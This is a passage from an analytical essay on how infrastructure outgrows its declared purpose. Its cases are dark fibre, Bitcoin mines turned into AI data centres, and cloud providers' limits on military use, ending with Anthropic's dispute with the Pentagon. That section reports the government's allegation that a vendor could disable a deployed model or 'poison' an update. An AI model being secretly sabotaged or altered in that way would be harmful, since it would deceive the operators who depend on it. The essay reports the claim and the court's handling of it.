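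The bombing reduced Iran's known capacity but ended most of what outsiders knew about it. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA told its members that it did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or condition, or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director, had told the UN Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The November report asked for "incremental steps" towards access. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

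Iran says its programme is peaceful, and blames the IAEA's lack of access on security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power station, which the bombing had not damaged.

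## Optical fibre and cryptocurrency mines

In 2002 the owners of America's long-distance optical fibre had few paying customers for the use they had built it for. Some owners of Bitcoin mines later found that other companies would pay more for their electricity supply than they could earn by mining. In both cases the capacity outlasted the original business plan, so we can see which parts of the installations were put to new uses.

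### Why firms laid so many strands

An optical fibre is a strand of glass about as thick as a hair. A laser at one end sends pulses of light, and a detector at the other turns them into electrical signals. Like a telegraph wire, the fibre can carry any kind of message.

Most of the cost of a new fibre route is for digging and permission to cross the land, and the glass is a small part. A company needs two strands, one for each direction, but fifty or even a hundred more pairs added only slightly to the cost, according to *Dark Fiber* (Corbato and Cotter, 2005). Some cables held 432 strands. Builders also buried spare plastic ducts so that they could add cable later without digging again. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko wrote in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023), a post to a mailing list for network engineers, that companies commonly laid four ducts and put cable in only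 one.

Engineers call fibre "dark" until someone attaches the lasers and other equipment that "light" it. An owner can light strands as customers arrive, using the newest equipment each time, so holding a large stock of dark fibre was ordinary prudence. Kraushaar reported to the Federal Communications Commission in *Fiber Deployment Update* that AT&T had lit only 53% of its long-distance fibre at the end of 1996, before the boom.

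Engineers then learned to send many colours of light down one strand at once, each as a separate channel. By 2002 a single strand could carry 80 channels of 10 gigabits per second, or 800 gigabits per second in total. Traffic on all American internet backbones, the main long-distance links, averaged about 300 gigabits per second that year. One strand could not have carried all of it, because traffic runs between many cities and peaks far above its average, but the comparison gives an idea of the surplus.

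Odlyzko (2002), in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, estimated that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001 the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold and the capacity of each strand a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. On these figures, there could have been a glut even if nobody had laid new fibre after 1997, though some of the older fibre could not have taken the new equipment.

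### The hundred-day claim

In 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growth of more than twelvefold a year. In a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen traced the figure to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecoms company WorldCom. People familiar with UUNet said it routinely counted the capacity of its lines as traffic. WorldCom conceded that traffic had rarely, if ever, grown so fast, but denied intending to mislead. Investors had mistaken a measure of built capacity for a measure of use.

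Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, then both researchers at AT&T, had already found much slower growth. They put it at about 100% a year in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998). In *Growth of the Internet* (2001), they explained that traffic had grown at the claimed rate in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought in the general public, but had since returned to roughly doubling each year. The last column below shows what traffic would have been if it had grown from their 1997 estimate at the hundred-day rate.

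| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | At the hundred-day rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 4.9–7.9 million |

Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if it had done so from the end of 1994, every American internet user would have been receiving about 5 megabits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most people still used modems that could carry about a hundredth of that or less.

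Some investors also argued that capacity creates its own demand. Jack Grubman, an influential Wall Street analyst, wrote in 1998 that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". Britain's academic network, JANET, doubled the capacity of its transatlantic link that May. Its managers reported brisk use, but Coffman and Odlyzko checked the records for the following days and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. Grubman may have been right in the very long run, but the companies had to repay their debts much sooner.

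Not everyone believed the hundred-day figure. Odlyzko learned from lawsuits after the crash that Global Crossing, which laid a cable across the Atlantic, had planned on traffic doubling once a year, which is about what happened. It had also assumed that rivals would struggle to obtain undersea cable, ships and permits. Rivals obtained them anyway, many encouraged by the exaggerated figure, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002 despite its roughly correct forecast of demand.

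### The crash and the second owners

Investment by publicly traded American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to the World Bank (2026). Dreazen reported that prices for capacity then fell by an average of 65% in each of two years, to about an eighth of their starting level. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by June 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Most of the long-haul data companies filed for bankruptcy, and WorldCom followed in July 2002. Caslon Analytics, a research website, counts 165 telecoms bankruptcies from 2001 to 2004.

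People usually illustrate the glut with an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that only 2.7% of American fibre was in use in 2002. Other estimates were much higher. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, reported that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had found 35% of fibre lit, but only about 3% of capacity in use on average. A strand counts as lit even if most of its channels are empty. Networks also need capacity for their busiest moments and spare lines for breakdowns, so Merrill Lynch put the historical average for capacity use at only 15%. OFS Fitel, an American fibre maker with a commercial interest in selling more fibre, used this point to predict a shortage by the winter of 2002, but the shortage didn't come.

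The economist Christiaan Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, argued that the overbuilding was narrower than people thought. The United States had 19 national networks in 2001, but many owned few of their routes and had instead bought or swapped rights, typically for 20 years, to use strands or duct space in another company's trench. By miles of route owned, the industry was about as concentrated as one with eight equal firms. Hogendorn concluded that the firms had not dug too many routes and the excess was in the shared rights. This is a useful correction about the number of routes, but it doesn't make the surplus of strands any smaller.

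The new owners paid very little. 360networks, a Canadian company, had spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that later sold for $18 million. By 2005 American universities and research bodies had acquired more than 27,000 route-miles of dark fibre between cities. The University of Wyoming, in a town of 27,000 people, had long struggled to get a fast connection at a reasonable price. A transcontinental cable happened to pass nearby, and the university obtained a pair of its strands to Denver.

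In 2004 the cable television company Comcast announced that it had 20-year rights to dark fibre on more than 19,000 route-miles, mainly from the carrier Level 3. EE World's *Comcast fiber net to have terabit potential* put the capital cost at about $100 million including equipment, or roughly $5,300 a mile. Google was also buying dark fibre, at "pennies on the dollar" according to WNYC Studios' *A Superhighway of One's Own*. Light Reading's *Google's Own Private Internet* (2005) described Google building a core network to deliver its own content. Google bought YouTube in 2006, and the network came to carry a great deal of video that Google had not owned when it started building.

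The builders said the fibre would carry internet traffic, and it did, but they were wrong about how soon the traffic would come and who would profit. Forecasts of what the traffic would contain were no more accurate. Coffman and Odlyzko, who had measured its volume correctly when most of the industry had not, expected people to download files and thought streaming video was unlikely to dominate. File sharing did lead for some years, but streaming later overtook it.

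### Fibre that nobody lit

Much of the fibre that companies laid around 2000 was probably never used. Odlyzko's impression, from talking to people in the industry, is that it stayed dark because better glass came on the market, but nobody seems to have published firm data. In some cases companies blew the newer fibre through the empty ducts. Lumen, which now owns Level 3's network, still does this. It plans to add 34 million miles of intercity fibre by the end of 2028, partly through ducts from the dot-com boom, according to Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025). Level 3 had laid as many as a dozen ducts on some routes. The old ducts don't go everywhere customers now want, so Lumen is also paying for new ones on 55 routes.

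By February 2026 Lumen had signed $13 billion of private network deals, mostly with the largest technology companies, according to RCR Wireless' *The dark days are over*. In July 2026 Google agreed to a dark fibre deal with Verizon worth more than $1 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*. The optimists of 1998 can cite these deals as support, but the deals came about 25 years too late to help the people who had lent the money.

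Other fibre stayed idle because it stopped just short of its customers. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that a few hundred feet of line from the street into a Seattle building could cost $200,000, more than the telecoms companies or their customers could pay. Operators also retired working fibre. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* notes that they switched off TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre cable, in 2002. It had opened in 1988, and one channel on the latest cables could carry about 18 times its total capacity.

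### From Bitcoin to AI

A Bitcoin mine is a building full of machines that compete to guess a number. Each machine combines a guess with a list of recent transactions and runs a fixed scrambling calculation on them. The first to get a result below a set threshold earns new bitcoins for its owner. Since about 2013 miners have used chips that do this calculation very fast and can do nothing else. When electricity costs more than a chip earns, the owner can sell the chip to a miner with cheaper power or scrap it.

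The rest of the mine is less specialised. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners are transforming into AI utilities based on math* lists what miners and AI companies both need, including cheap power, a nearby substation, industrial cooling and fibre links. The power connection matters most, because a new one can take years to get. Some mines took over an earlier user's power supply. Coinmint, for example, put its mine in a former aluminium smelter at Massena, New York.

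Buildings and cooling carry over less well, so converting a mine requires a good deal of rebuilding. Many mines are simple sheds cooled by fans, and their owners can shut the machines off whenever power gets expensive. AI chips produce much more heat per rack and often need liquid cooling, and their users expect them to run without interruption.

Core Scientific, an American miner that was bankrupt from December 2022 to January 2024, has made the most prominent conversions. In March 2024 it leased 16 megawatts in Austin, Texas, to CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI. Blockworks' *Miners continue money-conscious moves ahead of the Bitcoin halving* reported possible revenue of more than $100 million. The building had once housed Hewlett Packard, so it was probably easier to adapt than a mine. Larger deals for the mines themselves followed. Later in 2024 CoreWeave took another 112 megawatts,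 worth about $2 billion, which brought the expected total to $6.7 billion. Coinlive reported that CoreWeave would pay the whole cost of preparing the mining site.

By early 2025 Core Scientific expected a total of $10.2 billion in revenue over 12 years. According to crypto.news, it would contribute $104 million of the capital cost, about 1% of that revenue, and CoreWeave would pay the rest. Core Scientific planned to use 900 of its 1,300 megawatts for hosting and keep 400 for mining. If it does, Bitcoin mining will use about 31% of the power, and a forecaster who had given that declared purpose an 80% chance would have done worse than one who gave five possible uses equal chances.

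CryptoSlate calculates that CoreWeave pays about $121 a month per kilowatt, and that the AI cloud company Fluidstack pays another miner, Cipher, about $149. Tenants usually pay for electricity as well. The miner gets a fixed rent instead of an income that depends on the price of Bitcoin, but it relies on the tenant being able to pay. CoreWeave, founded in 2016, has promised to pay for 12 years.

Mining had become less profitable. In April 2024 Bitcoin halved the reward for miners, as it does about every four years. CARNM's *Data center developers are zeroing in on a new target*, from 2026, put the price of a bitcoin at around $70,000, down from about $124,000 in October 2025 and below the cost of mining one. It also reported that technology companies were signing leases before miners had finished converting their sites. But nobody knows exactly how many mines developers could convert, and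 those with poor fibre links or unreliable power may never find another use.

### Which layer passes to a new use

If built capacity excludes uses that need major rebuilding, a Bitcoin mine's capacity never included AI hosting, but the capacity of its grid connection did, because the connection could supply almost any large user of electricity. A forecaster would have expected only Bitcoin or scrap from looking at the chips, but many more uses, including AI, from looking at the substation. In fibre networks, the equivalent of the grid connection is the duct, which can take any cable that fits. A fibre strand can carry any signal, but newer lasers may need better glass. The part that is easiest to reuse is usually the most general one, and it often cost the most to build.

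Hogendorn seems to say the reverse. In his paper, ducts and rights-of-way "have no alternative use" and are not fungible, while lasers and switches are, because their owners can resell them or move them to another route. He is right that ducts and rights-of-way are not fungible between places, but the routes did have an earlier use. Fibre builders generally followed railways, highways and gas pipelines, and some ran cable through abandoned pipes. Qwest, one of the largest new networks, began as a division of the Southern Pacific Railroad. Being fixed in place may even help a route find new uses, because a failed company's creditors can ship its lasers elsewhere but have to sell the trench where it is, at whatever price they can get.

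The use of a technology often changes when its owner does, largely because the new owner pays less for it. Buyers of fibre from bankrupt companies did not have to earn back the cost of digging the trenches, so uses that could never have covered that cost became worthwhile, such as a fast link for one university in Wyoming. Western Union, however, found new customers for its surplus telegraph circuits while remaining in business.

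Mines changed use for the opposite reason, because the new user could pay more than the old one. Core Scientific benefited by leasing space to CoreWeave, without having to sell anything. CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares for the whole company in July 2025, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025). Core Scientific's shareholders voted the offer down that October, but CoreWeave remained a tenant, and its leases already let it decide what the computers in its part of the buildings would do.

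CoreWeave had itself started as a cryptocurrency miner and moved to AI in 2019 without a new owner. It had mined Ethereum on graphics chips, which can also render films and train AI models, so even its chips were still useful after its plans changed.

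## Cloud computing platforms

CoreWeave fills the Bitcoin miners' buildings it leased with computers and rents out the computers. Cloud companies like it build computing capacity for thousands of customers, who decide how to use it, but the provider can cut any of them off. Providers also publish rules about what customers may not do, and some large customers have wanted to break or remove those rules.

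### What a provider rents out and what it can see

A customer rents storage or a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate computer. Software called a hypervisor isolates the virtual machines, so a bank and a games company can use the same computer without seeing each other's data. Customers can install whatever they like on their virtual machines. Providers also rent out finished services, such as databases, speech transcription and AI models.

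Sharing servers among customers lowers the cost of spare capacity. Brooker (2023), in *Surprising Scalability of Multitenancy*, observes that most discussion of cloud economics concerns slow changes in demand, such as fewer people shopping at night. Sharing also smooths out random bursts. Suppose a customer needs 10 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 5. To cover demand up to three standard deviations above the average, it needs 25 servers on its own. If 10,000 such customers share, and their bursts are unrelated, they need 100,000 servers on average, and the standard deviation of the total is 5 × √10,000 = 500. They can cover the same range with about 101,500 servers, or 10.15 each. Real customers are often busy at the same times, so the saving is smaller. A provider gains most from customers whose bursts are unrelated, which gives it a commercial reason not to specialise in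 one purpose.

A cloud provider's meters record who holds the account, which services they use, how much data they store and how much traffic they send, but not what the data is about. Providers own the machines and could often find out more, but they promise not to look, and customers can encrypt their files. Few banks would rent from a company that read their records. Cloud providers normally try to know as little as possible, unlike French telegraph clerks, who copied every message in full. On a classified government network, a provider may not be able to see the work at all.

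Providers rely on terms of service, a kind of stated intent that lists forbidden uses. A provider can enforce them by switching off services or refusing to renew a contract, but first it has to learn that somebody has broken them.

### Amazon's purpose in 2006

Amazon launched its storage service, S3, on 14 March 2006, and began renting out virtual machines that August. In a press release, *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006), Amazon described S3 as a service for software developers, who could store any amount of data and retrieve it at any time "from anywhere on the web". Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, described a wider mission in All Things Distributed's *S3* (2006), that of opening all the basic components of Amazon's own platform to outsiders.

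Like Morse's "transmission of intelligence", these stated purposes were so broad that almost any use would have fit them. One of the first users was Stardust@home, whose volunteers searched millions of images for grains of interstellar dust. According to Amazon's *The earliest AWS customers who helped build the cloud*, the scientist in charge had no idea who else was testing the service until Amazon announced it. eWEEK reported that by late August customers had stored more than 800 million objects at 15 cents a gigabyte per month, and that Amazon allowed any kind of software storage.

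Amazon probably didn't start its cloud service to rent out computers that it had bought for the Christmas rush and that stood idle for the rest of the year, as a popular story claims. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, calls the story a myth. Willison (2011) quotes Vogels as saying that the service would have used up the retailer's excess capacity within two months of launch. Jeff Barr, who promoted the service to developers, also denied the story, according to the 2008 blog post *Amazon S3 was not built on spare capacity*. Amazon's staff no doubt prefer to be credited with foresight, and Vogels gave no figures. But the story doesn't make much sense anyway, because customers would have needed the machines in December too.

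On launch day, Network Computing's *Amazon Launches Storage Service That Could Bring Closer Competition With Google* (2006) described the service in similar terms, as an attempt to get some cash out of Amazon's huge investment in computing. Adam Selipsky, an Amazon vice-president, told the magazine that the aim was to free developers from worrying about where to keep their data.

The idea that Amazon was reusing something is partly true. Vogels later explained in All Things Distributed's *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon S3* (2021) that Amazon's engineers realised in 2005 that most of the shop's data, such as product pictures, needed a kind of storage that nobody sold on the scale they wanted. They designed this storage for Amazon's needs and offered it to everyone. Amazon could reuse the design and its skill in running the system, but it had to keep buying computers.

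Vogels also said that Amazon had thought its cloud business might grow as big as its retail business. In 2024 the cloud business brought in about 17% of Amazon's sales but 58% of its operating profit.

### Intelligence and defence customers

In 2013 the CIA agreed to pay Amazon up to $600 million over ten years for a private cloud. Amazon copied the design of its existing cloud rather than diverting its existing computers to intelligence work. The new system ran on a network separate from the public internet, and from 2014 it served the other American intelligence agencies too.

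Spread evenly over ten years, the contract was worth $60 million a year, or about 2% of Amazon's 2013 cloud revenue of $3.1 billion. Intelligence work made up a small share of spending, but as with the population registers, that share is a poor measure of how much the work mattered.

The CIA divided the successor contract among five companies in 2020. The Pentagon first tried to use one supplier, and in October 2019 chose Microsoft for a contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the choice. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, and in December 2022 it let Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total. With four suppliers, it can more easily do without one that objects to a particular job.

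### Google and Project Maven

The Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to use software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage, because its drones filmed more video than its analysts could watch. Google, a subcontractor, supplied image-recognition tools and staff to adapt them, so it knew far more about the work than a cloud provider usually does. Most Google employees knew nothing about the work until early 2018, and the news site Gizmodo made it public that March.

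Google said that the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". More than 3,000 employees signed a letter arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", whatever limits it put on this project. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Six days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles in which the company said it would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Robert Work, who had founded Maven as deputy defence secretary, complained that Google was refusing to help the Pentagon while running an AI centre in China.

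In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles.

Maven continued after Google withdrew its engineers and AI tools, and Google was still willing to rent out its general-purpose computing capacity. In March 2019 the Intercept, an investigative news site, reported that another company would take over Google's part and run some of the work on ordinary computers rented from Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became Maven's main contractor, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on its contract to almost $1.3 billion. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven's software had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. So "non-offensive" did not describe the programme for long, and the employees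 who signed the letter predicted its use better than Google did.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values to support national security. The new principles still refer to human oversight and international law. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to AI models, starting with Google's Gemini.

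Google's promise lasted six years and eight months. It kept the company's AI staff out of Maven, and the change of contractor may have slowed the project. But the promise does not seem to have changed what the Pentagon wanted the software to do, and the Pentagon found another supplier willing to provide it.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Leaked documents showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped it choose bombing targets in Gaza. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021 to discuss moving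 secret material to Azure. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

In May 2025, before the Guardian's report, Microsoft said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the report, Microsoft hired a law firm, Covington & Burling, to supervise another review. The reviewers read Microsoft's own financial records, documents, emails and messages, but did not open the unit's files because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy.

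On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and how much storage it used in the Netherlands. Microsoft switched off some storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry, saying that it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It continued to supply other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

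Microsoft therefore had useful evidence all along, since it must have measured the storage to bill for it. It acted only after journalists, with the help of leaks, found out what the unit was storing.

The Israeli military said in August that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing intercepted calls. An Israeli official told reporters after the cut-off that losing the service had not harmed the army's operational capabilities. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted. One of its sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft's rule changed where the recordings were kept but did not stop the surveillance.

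Amazon and Google have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported that the contract barred both companies from suspending Israel's access, even if they thought Israel had broken their terms of service. Both companies denied that the contract let them evade their legal obligations. If the report is right, Israel foresaw a dispute like the one with Microsoft and used the contract to remove the providers' main means of enforcement.

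### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a dispute with the US Defense Department over a similar demand. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

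The limits on the department's use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see whether the department obeyed them, because it had no access to the department's prompts or to the risk score that a monitoring system assigned to each prompt. The system could not block anything, and once the department had a model, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. But the commercial version of Claude had safeguards that could intervene. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

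In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare autonomously. The department thought the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own.

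Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

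Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the department and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and formally designated it a supply chain risk the following week.

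Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and said Anthropic might disable or change it during a military operation. He also said Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. By his later account, its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. Michael objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei had assured the department that the company had no objection to it.

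After Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a deployed model, the government argued instead that the danger lay in updates, because Anthropic could "poison" a later version before handing it over. The new argument was better in one respect, because a customer that wants the latest models needs its supplier's cooperation every few months. But Anthropic had evidence that the department and cloud companies tested each new model before use, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would be inadequate.

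According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the department relied on two statutes for its designations, so the company challenged them in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
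| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, though she said the department was free to choose another vendor. The appeals court was more willing to defer to the government. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the vendor might be reason enough for the supply-risk label (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Those two later formed the majority, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a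 supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Clearinghouse, a litigation database, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

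### Where the military work went

Replacing Claude at the Pentagon took months. On 17 March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that American forces were still using it in operations in Iran, and that the department would need more than a month to begin replacing it. Scientific American explained that staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement had to pass security reviews before handling classified work.

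OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater". Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals also began calling small AI companies.

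Michael told reporters that by 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude and expected to finish that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier, and that its users had since tried models from OpenAI and xAI. Michael said they liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. In eight years, Maven had lost two AI suppliers that set limits on military use and continued without them.

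The dispute did not show whether Anthropic's limits had ever prevented anything. No evidence has emerged that the department used Claude for the two purposes Anthropic prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, or had definite plans to. Microsoft switched off particular services for one unit, whereas the department moved all its classified work away from Anthropic, including everything Anthropic was willing to support. Whether the department can pursue either prohibited use in future will depend on the law, its own policies and its contracts with the new suppliers. At most, Anthropic's refusal delayed such uses by some months.

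The dispute may also have left the next company that sets a limit with less leverage. Michael said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that its first priority was now to have several. Anthropic's limits were a serious obstacle in February partly because the department had no other model ready for its classified systems.

The government did not fully follow its stated intentions either. Trump wrote in February that it would not do business with Anthropic again. In April, after Lin's injunction suspended the ban, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy the model.

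## What the five histories share and where they differ

In all five histories, people eventually used the equipment for something its builders had not announced. These uses varied widely in how soon they began and how much of the capacity they took up. The table compares seven installations because it separates a population register from the machines that could process it, and a Bitcoin mine from a fibre network. The two installations in each pair had different histories.

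| Installation | Declared purpose | Other uses within its capacity | Main use about twenty years on | Did the controller change? | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American telegraph, from 1844 | Public message service run by the Post Office | Train control, price tickers, betting | Business messages | Yes, from the government to private companies | Almost nothing per message |
| Hollerith's machines, from 1890 | Counting the census | Health statistics, picking out people by characteristic | Probably business records | Each new customer chose its own use | A new tabulator that could add |
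| Dutch population register, from 1940 | Town-hall business and social research | Finding people by religion or ancestry | Town-hall business | Yes, through invasion, and again at the liberation | Some months of clerical work |
| CIRUS reactor, from 1960 | "Peaceful purposes only" | Plutonium for explosives | Research, medical isotopes and plutonium | No | A reprocessing plant |
| American long-distance fibre, from about 2000 | Internet traffic | Private networks | Internet traffic, much of it video | Often, through bankruptcy | New lasers at each end |
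| Core Scientific's Bitcoin mines | Mining | Supplying other large users of power | Too early to say, but the company plans to use 69% of its power for hosting | Partly, through leases | Extensive rebuilding, mostly at the tenant's expense |
| Amazon's cloud, from 2006 | Storage and computing for developers | Almost any computing | Almost any computing, for companies and governments | No, but customers choose the use | Almost nothing |

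Stated purposes predicted the kind of use better than they predicted who would control the technology or profit from it. Morse wanted a government telegraph, the fibre builders expected to collect the income themselves, and Methorst designed the Dutch register for Dutch officials.

### Scoring the cases

The table compares the score of a forecaster who gives the declared purpose 80% with the score for equal odds, which is always −1.61. The shares below are rough, and some are guesses.

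| Installation | Share that went to the declared purpose | Intent forecaster's score | Where the judgement lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| American telegraph, 1890 | Just over 50% | About −1.6 | Whether a bet on wheat prices counts as an ordinary message |
| Hollerith's machines, about 1910 | Perhaps 25% | −2.3 | A guess from the kinds of customers he had |
| Dutch register | Over 95% | −0.4 or better | Treats the use that helped to kill people as a small one |
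| CIRUS | 90% or 10% | −0.5 or −2.7 | Whether to count research work or plutonium |
| American fibre, about 2020 | Nearly all of the traffic | −0.2 | Ignores the strands that nobody lit |
| Core Scientific, as planned | 31% | −2.1 | Whether a rebuilt mine is still the same installation |
| Amazon's cloud | Nearly 100% | −0.2 | The purpose was broad enough to fit almost anything |

CIRUS is the hardest to score because a reactor makes isotopes and plutonium at the same time. Judged by its staff's daily work, it was mainly a research reactor. But analysts generally assume that India also used its plutonium in later weapons, and measuring use by weight of plutonium might lead to the opposite conclusion.

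The intent forecaster therefore wins three times, loses twice and roughly ties once, and CIRUS could go either way. This tally depends more on how broadly one reads the declared purpose than on the equipment. If Hollerith's purpose was tabulating records and Core Scientific's was running computers, both losses become wins. If the fibre builders' purpose was to sell capacity at a profit, the forecaster's win there becomes a loss. Anyone who scores a declaration after the event can choose the reading that suits them, so a fair test would have to fix the reading beforehand.

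### The selection problem

Counting famous cases makes declared purposes look less reliable than they are, and the error can be large. Suppose 5 of every 100 installations end up mainly serving a purpose other than the declared one, and historians are twenty times as likely to write about one of those 5 as about one of the other 95. The histories would then describe about 100 installations that departed from their declared purpose for every 95 that kept to it. Someone who read them all would conclude that declared purposes fail about half the time, when the true rate is 5%.

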